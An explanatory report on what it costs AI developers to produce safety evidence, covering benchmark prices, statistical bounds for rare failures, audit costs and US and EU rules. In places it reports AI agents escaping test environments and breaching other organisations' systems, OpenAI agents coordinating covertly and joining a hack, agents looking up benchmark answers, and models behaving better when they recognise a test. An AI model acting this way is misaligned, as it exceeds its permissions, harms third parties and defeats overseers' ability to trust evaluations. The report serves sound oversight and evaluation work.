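# The Cost of Producing AI Safety Evidence and Its Effect on Which Safety Practices Developers Adopt

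## What assurance evidence is and who must produce it

Assurance evidence is the test results, documents and audit findings that an AI developer produces to convince people outside the development team, such as regulators, customers, insurers or the public, that a system is safe enough. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have published more and more of it, at first by choice and more recently also because the law requires it. Apart from what a company spends on making its systems safe, producing this evidence takes computing power and staff time, incurs auditors' fees and causes delay.

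A filter that blocks help with biological weapons illustrates the difference. It is typically a second, smaller model that reads what users type and what the main model writes, and stops the exchange if it turns to, say, growing a dangerous pathogen. To build and run one, a developer needs biologists to define what is dangerous, examples to train the filter on, computing power to check every conversation, and staff to help the legitimate researchers it blocks by mistake. These are implementation costs, the costs of carrying out a safety practice whether or not anyone outside the developer ever learns that it works.

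Suppose a regulator asks how the developer knows that the filter works. The developer has to pay people to attack the filter and count how often they get through. It also has to measure what a novice could do with the model when the filter is off, since otherwise nobody can tell how much harm the filter prevents. Someone must then write up the results for readers who did not see the tests, and if an auditor wants to repeat them, the developer may have to delay the release. All of this is part of the evidence cost, which is the cost of producing assurance evidence, including delay and the developer's staff time.

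A safeguard that costs little to run can still be expensive to produce evidence for. A filter may be cheap to run but very expensive to prove effective, while a written rule that staff must escalate suspicious accounts is easy to document regardless of how much it achieves. Some spending serves both purposes, as when engineers attack their own filter to find its holes and the results later go to a regulator. Only the extra work, such as repeating the attacks on the final version or preparing the results for outsiders, counts as evidence cost, so a company's total testing bill will usually overstate that cost.

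Running the filter is largely a variable cost, because every conversation uses computing power. Producing evidence about the filter is closer to a fixed cost. A campaign of attacks on a given model costs about the same whether the model has ten thousand users or a billion, though a new model may need a new campaign.

Who pays for assurance evidence depends on a company's place in the supply chain. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Downstream developers build products on a model, usually one that another company trained. They can test their own products but normally cannot inspect how the model was developed, so they rely on whatever evidence the frontier developer provides. They may also have to produce evidence of their own. In the European Union, makers of products that the AI Act classes as high-risk must complete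 a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements before it is sold.

### Tests, documents and outside examination

The most direct evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers usually run them against thresholds set in advance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. One way to test for this is an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials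 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested whether the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

A single success is enough to show, with little doubt, that a model can do something. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. Testers use elicitation to rule out the second explanation by drawing out the model's full ability, and seven of the twelve policies commit the company to doing this.

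Tests of a safeguard run into a related problem, because showing that failures are rare takes many attempts. If *n* independent attacks on a filter all fail, the true success rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, since (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand failed attacks, the success rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million failed attacks, and even then the bound holds only if real attackers use the same sorts of attack as the testers. Evidence about rare failures is therefore expensive even without administrative overhead.

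Testing can also be hazardous. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. The cost of an evaluation therefore includes a secure test environment.

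Documents about the system and the company cover what tests leave out. They include published safety policies, reports that accompany a new model, incident records and the papers of a quality management system, which are a company's written procedures for controlling how it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. Outsiders can use these documents to see what a company has promised, who is responsible and which risks it considered, and to hold it to its promises. Documents cannot show that staff followed a procedure on a given day or that the procedure works. All twelve policies in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but that reveals little about how strong the safeguards are.

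A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the biological weapons filter, the top claim might be that releasing the model does not materially raise the chance of an attack. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the unfiltered model gives a novice only limited help, that the filter stops nearly all attempts to get that help, and that the company notices and bans people who keep trying. Each claim needs its own evidence. The format makes weak steps easier to find, but a premise that nobody has tested remains unsupported.

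A developer has an interest in the outcome of its own safety assessments. A third-party audit addresses this by having an independent organisation examine the developer's safety claims, systems or practices. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its written procedures and commitments and whether its test results are reliable. How much an audit shows depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, so in January 2026 Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives.

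The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out conditions for a credible audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. However, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they probably also make the audit slower and harder for anyone else to check.

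### What frontier developers must produce as of December 2026

In Europe, the main instrument is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most capable models, those the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is law, and developers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet its duties. Signatories write a safety framework, evaluate their models, and send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A statement of principles cannot meet this requirement, because a developer has to test a model to place it below a measurable tier.

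California's SB 53 is binding law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes, and most of what it demands is documents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with large revenues. Those developers must:

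- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

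Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not require particular tests or an outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could in principle be modest. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the documents some weight, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way of generating evidence, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to check. But the law firm Akerman wrote, before Illinois acted, that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism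 for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. New York's legislature had at first passed an audit requirement in its similar RAISE Act. Negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers when its act was signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million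 for each later one are small compared with these developers' revenues.

The Illinois auditor examines compliance, much of it with a framework that the developer wrote itself. A company that faithfully carried out a modest framework could pass, while one that promised more and fell short in places would have its deviations listed. The audit still has some value, since outsiders now mostly have to take a developer's word that it keeps its promises, but it gives developers a reason to promise things that they can easily document.

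Other state laws establish or study oversight of AI auditors but do not yet require developers to hire one. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill before it was signed, it would open the register by 1 January 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from covered audits from that date. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a licensing scheme, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These measures concern the supply of auditors,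 which will affect what an audit costs.

The nearest deadlines come from a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX in its place) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows closely, commits each company to four layers of control:

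1. internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino reports. The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points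 out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

### Two questions about the cost of evidence

These demands leave developers largely free to choose their safety practices, but favor practices that a company can show to others. The first question is whether the cost of producing evidence distorts that choice. A developer with a limited safety budget might prefer a published procedure to a better safeguard whose effect would take thousands of expert hours to demonstrate. Or it might build the better safeguard without demonstrating its effect. The evidence would then mislead outsiders, but the system would be no less safe.

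The second question is whether the cost of producing evidence favours established companies. A hypothetical cost of $5 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 10 per cent for one with $50 million. Several of the laws above exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties, so the answer depends on which companies actually have to pay, and on whether customers ask for the same evidence when it isn't legally required.

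## What it costs to evaluate a frontier model

Whether the cost of evidence distorts developers' choices depends partly on its size. Evaluations have the best-documented public costs, because several research groups have published what they paid to run them. Their figures range from a few cents for one attempt at a simple task to about $400,000 for studying a single incident.

Most of these figures concern agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides when it should try again. The cost of running one agent on one benchmark is

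run cost = *T* × *k* × *c*

where *T* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of attempts at each task and *c* the average price of an attempt, which is mostly the fee for the text that the model reads and writes. An agent that attempts 165 tasks once each at $0.85 an attempt costs about $140 to run.

This formula covers only the agent's own work. Someone has to build the tasks first and, if the score is to mean anything in human terms, pay people to attempt them too. Elicitation adds a further run for every scaffold or set of instructions that testers try. Afterwards someone has to grade the answers and read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, to see whether it earned its score honestly. A fuller formula is

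total = *B* + *H* + *s* × *T* × *k* × (*c* + *g* + *r*)

where *B* is the cost of building and setting up the tasks, *H* the cost of the human comparison, *s* the number of set-ups tried, and *g* and *r* the costs of grading and reading one attempt. Testers can spread *B* and *H* over many models, but they pay the rest again for each new one. The formula still omits delay, secure test environments and the fees for a full audit.

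The parts of this total that most clearly count as evidence cost are the extra repetitions and transcript reading that outsiders require.

### The price of a run

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, has the most complete cost records. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, an average of $1.84 each.

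Costs vary widely around this average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later collected the costs of 242 HAL runs, which totaled about $46,000. Running a typical agent once on all seven benchmarks he priced costs roughly $800, but a single run of an expensive agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, cost $2,829. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, adds prices for benchmarks of longer technical work. The table gives Ndzomga's medians and maximums for four HAL benchmarks and the article's estimates for the other three.

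| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | median $22, maximum $180 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | median $140, maximum $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | median $163, maximum $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live websites | median $276, maximum $1,610 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research tasks of up to 8 hours | $140 to $840, computing only |
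| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Part of the range comes from model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (word fragments) when HAL tested it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The scaffold also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Exgentic found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks in a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups. A budget based only on the model and the benchmark can therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

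Spending more does not reliably draw out more of a model's ability. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues found that giving models more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. This makes elicitation hard to budget for. A tester who gets a low score cannot prove a serious attempt by showing how much it cost, and has to try other set-ups. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, researchers don't yet understand how scaffolds, fine-tuning and other improvements made after a model's main training will affect its performance, so nobody can say in advance how many set-ups are enough.

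These sums are small for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but not for outsiders. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each costs more than $150,000, and the article reports that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists are now limited more by money than by technical ability.

Costs per attempt are also likely to rise as testers move to longer tasks. METR compared how well six models and human programmers could speed up the training of a small language model. It let the models use up to $10,000 of computing, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is more than 5,000 times the average cost of an attempt in HAL.

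### Tasks, people and transcripts

Building a benchmark takes expert labour that is not included in the price of running it. PaperBench required people to write 8,316 grading criteria, more than 400 for each paper. Setting up an existing benchmark also takes work. Kapoor and colleagues report that it could take a person-week before they built shared software for the purpose, and that building the software was a significant engineering project. In December 2023, METR offered people outside its staff a bounty for task ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations.

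AI has not yet taken over this work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can write test code quickly, but in this task they did not show similar skill at deciding what is worth testing.

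Human baselines can cost far more than the agent runs they are compared with. METR's HCAST collection contains software tasks that take engineers between about one minute and 30 hours, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for human work in its comparison on language-model training. At that rate, one attempt at a 30-hour task would cost $4,500. RE-Bench's baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours, so their time would cost up to about $85,000. An agent needs at most $840 of computing for one pass through the same benchmark. The gap widens as agents improve, because testers then need tasks that take people weeks. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $24,000, and a baseline needs several people.

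Uplift trials have the same problem because they measure people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. At $150 an hour, each participant's eight hours would be worth $1,200.

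Safety thresholds for biology concern novices, who are cheaper to hire, but a trial may need many of them. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices complete a task without the model and 20 per cent with it. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Paying all 400 for eight hours at an assumed $30 an hour would cost $96,000, not including laboratory space, supervision and safety precautions. A smaller trial might fail to detect the difference, and a developer could then present that result as reassuring.

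Grading is nearly free when a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, but expensive when it requires judgement. On PaperBench, running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model costs about $8,000. Grading the results with a small model, o3-mini, adds $1,320. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as running the agent. Cheap graders can also be badly wrong. For example, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks under TAU-bench's original scoring.

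Such faults are one reason to read transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others that used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The researchers also found that one TAU-bench scaffold had leaked data to the agent, so they had to discard the results from that scaffold after paying for the runs.

The 21,730 attempts produced about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. A person reading at an ordinary 250 words a minute would need roughly 125,000 hours to read it all, although much of the text repeats earlier context. Having a model read everything once would cost about $37,500 at Claude Opus 4.1's input price, nearly as much as the runs themselves, or $250 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The researchers used a model to help inspect the logs of four benchmarks. The cost of an evaluation can therefore depend as much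 on who reads the logs, and how closely, as on the choice of agent.

### Investigating an incident

Reading transcripts accounted for most of the known cost of the largest public investigation of agent behaviour so far. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. According to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

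The three investigators used roughly $400,000 in API credits, the prepaid fees for using OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web (2026). They had planned to stay for two days but stayed for six. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, which is why one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation." Even if all three worked eight hours every day, their time on site would be worth only about $22,000 at $150 an hour. Two months at the same daily rate would use about $4 million in credits.

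OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment. METR can afford this because donors support it, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Since donors paid for some of the work, a developer's own accounts can understate what the evidence cost. The arrangement also has a weakness, because an investigator who needs $400,000 of computing from the company under investigation depends on that company's goodwill to finish.

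More money would not have solved every problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95 per cent of the activity, and pointed out that the model reading the transcripts had itself taken part in some of the misconduct. In addition, 7 per cent of the transcripts were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Spending more on reading transcripts cannot correct false ones. Checking them requires independent logs or experiments on the models, which only the developer can make possible.

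### Repetition and rare failures

Most published benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task, which saves money but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an agent solves 60 per cent of 50 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. This margin doesn't account for any difference between the tasks and real use.

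Running each task several times shows whether an agent succeeds consistently. On TAU-bench, one agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Eight attempts per task would raise the cost of HAL's evaluations from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

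Safety claims often need far more repetition than this. The bound mentioned earlier, for a filter that stops all *n* independent attacks, is the failure rate *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same rule gives the number of miles a self-driving car must drive without a crash to show that crashes are rare.

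A developer therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free trials to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 trials. At HAL's average of $1.84 per trial, these would cost about $55,000. The cost depends heavily on the kind of trial. At the median price of a SWE-bench task, $3.26, the total is about $98,000, and at the highest price Ndzomga records for such a task, $32, it is $960,000. If each trial were as long as replicating a PaperBench paper, which costs about $475, the total would exceed $14 million. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

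Independence is the assumption most likely to be false. If every attempt at a TAU-bench task had the same independent 60 per cent chance of success, an agent would succeed eight times in a row only 1.7 per cent of the time (0.6<sup>8</sup>). The actual figure was 25 per cent, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again. Repeating a task therefore provides less information than trying a new one.

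The same applies to attacks on a safeguard. A team might run 30,000 trials using 100 small variations on each of 300 attacks. If the variations on an attack always succeed or fail together, the team has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If their results are only partly correlated, a standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per attack and ρ is the correlation. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900. Devising thousands of truly different attacks takes human skill or a very good automated attacker, so a low price per trial can understate the cost of the evidence.

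A second problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean record in testing is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. If it recognises 90 per cent of 30,000 trials as tests, only 3,000 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and the bound weakens to 1 in 1,000. Testers may not know which 3,000 these are, and if the model recognises every trial, running more of them doesn't help. The remedy is to make tests more realistic or to observe the model in actual use. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. That would move much of the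 cost from computing to staff time and security.

### How far testers can cut the cost

Savings are largest for static benchmarks, on which a model only answers questions. Running HELM, a broad collection of such tests from 2022, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues later found that testers could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. Many questions in these benchmarks are redundant, because a model that answers one correctly will usually answer similar ones correctly.

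Agent benchmarks contain dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, so there are fewer to remove, and each remaining task still needs a long and expensive attempt. Ndzomga tested a simple method that keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent solves, or none does, cannot separate a better agent from a worse one. In his statistical model, the information from a task is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of solving it, and is greatest when *q* is one half. The method removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, which reduces costs by a factor of about two to three and a half.

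Testing agents on a selected subset of tasks preserved their rankings well. Across the tests, the best selection methods put at least 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The selected tasks explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the easiest test, but 65 per cent for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54 per cent when the agents were split at random. On Online Mind2Web, with an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

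This loss matters more for safety than for leaderboards. A ranking is enough for choosing the better of two products, but it can't show a developer whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, because all the ranked models could be dangerous, or none. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at major transitions in capability. He left the SciCode benchmark out of his main results because only four of its 65 tasks fell within the 30 to 70 per cent range.

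Testers have almost no general way to compress benchmarks that require an agent to train models. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each. Testers can shorten the runs or drop datasets, but they then measure something narrower.

Early stopping saves money mainly when a safeguard is worse than claimed. If a safeguard actually fails once in 100 trials, a tester will see the first failure after 100 trials on average, at a cost of $184 at HAL's price, and can reject a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 without running the other 29,900 trials. A safeguard that meets the claim costs more to test because it needs all 30,000 trials.

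Stopping rules can also introduce bias if the developer chooses them after seeing results. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the developer restarts the series after each failure, with minor fixes that don't lower the failure rate, the chance that at least one of ten series has no failures is about 40 per cent. An outsider who sees only that series will be misled. Developers can guard against this by fixing the rule in advance and reporting every series, including those that ended early.

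Skilled attackers can also find weaknesses at low cost. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, six person-weeks would cost $36,000, which is less than the cost of 30,000 automated trials at HAL's average price. The exercise showed that particular weaknesses exist, but it cannot produce a failure rate because the attackers deliberately looked for the weakest points. If they had found nothing, readers would have had to judge the attackers' skill to decide how much that result meant.

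Evaluators can cut costs by measuring an easier proxy for the thing of interest. In PaperBench's Code-Dev version, graders assess an agent's code without running it. This lowers the cost of an evaluation from about $9,500 to $4,200, but no longer shows whether the code reproduces the paper's results. For its comparison on language-model training, METR used a proxy for a human baseline instead of paying people to repeat the work. It interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public project and asked a model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, a figure that METR considers very uncertain, according to The Decoder. Their agreement is some reassurance, but both methods reconstruct past effort, and the contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

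Sharing results would avoid some of these losses. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same model on the same benchmark, and most publish only a final score. If they published complete transcripts in a common format, others could check the grading or look for misconduct without paying for new runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. Its estimate assumes people will rely on each other's runs. An auditor who doubts a developer's results may have to repeat at least some of the runs, and every new model needs new tests.

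## What documentation and outside audits cost frontier developers

Besides test runs, an outside audit involves reading internal documents and interviewing staff, and the developer needs people to answer the auditors' questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, gives the main public price estimates. It puts a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one at $1 million or more. The developer's own staff time could cost as much as the audit fee, and a delayed release could cost far more than both.

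### From contract to report

An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope, the auditor's access and the right to publish. Lawyers and senior staff on both sides spend time negotiating it, often from scratch, because most assessments of frontier models still run under confidential, one-off contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, recommends baseline terms that could shorten these negotiations.

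An audit's scope largely determines its price. A narrow audit is cheap, but its findings can be correct and still mislead. For instance, an audit of a developer's public model may find good controls while an internal model with wider permissions carries more risk. Vague safety claims also add to the cost, because auditors must first work out what would count as evidence against them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

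The developer then has to give the auditors access without exposing its trade secrets or the model itself to theft. It can give them monitored laptops or have them work on its premises, but either way its security engineers have to set up and supervise their access. Software may eventually replace some of this work. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that hides the evaluator's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator, but only on small models that are not in commercial use.

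Gathering evidence probably takes the most staff time on both sides. The auditors run tests, read logs and interview employees, while the developer's engineers prepare versions of the model without safeguards and find and explain old records. Computing can also be a large expense. METR's investigators used $400,000 in credits at OpenAI in six days, which would have paid for an entire basic audit.

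Before publication, the developer checks the draft for factual errors and for information it wants to withhold. This review takes legal and security staff time, and it can make the evidence less useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

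Developers do not publish their own costs for outside audits, so the table below estimates them for a six-month audit. The lower figures assume that an employee costs $350,000 a year, which is the figure IFP, a US think tank, uses for the full cost of technical staff at the federal government's AI testing centre. The upper figures assume $1 million, since frontier developers pay more than governments. The lawyers' rate of $800 an hour, the staff numbers and the computing range are also assumptions.

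| Step | What the developer supplies | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 200 hours of lawyers' time | $160,000 |
| Secure access | 2 engineers for 3 months | $175,000 to $500,000 |
| Documents and questions | 2 employees for 6 months | $350,000 to $1 million |
| Interviews | 40 interviews, 4 staff hours each | $31,000 to $89,000 |
| Computing | test runs and transcript reading | $100,000 to $400,000 |
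| Review of the draft | 100 lawyers' hours and 400 staff hours | $158,000 to $302,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $1 million to $2.5 million** |

A well-organised company might need half as many hours, but its own costs would still add substantially to an auditor's fee of $1 million. The total excludes delay and the implementation cost of fixing whatever the auditors find.

Much of this spending recurs. A new model, an added tool or a relaxed filter can make an audit's conclusions out of date within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions their conclusions depend on, and want each audit to expire when those conditions change.

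### What the four assurance levels buy

The AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust. The table gives the scope, limits and estimated price of each level.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
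| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to key systems, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
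| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is of little use for judging the company's other systems. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, compare release records with written policy, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

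An AAL-3 audit would cover all of the company's activities. Auditors would review major decisions as they happen and check computing records for undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company has ample resources and is trying to cheat. They would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Such an audit might be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

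Brundage and colleagues call their prices loose estimates with very high uncertainty and do not break them down. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible today, so their AAL-4 price is an estimate for a service that nobody can buy yet. In January 2026 they thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

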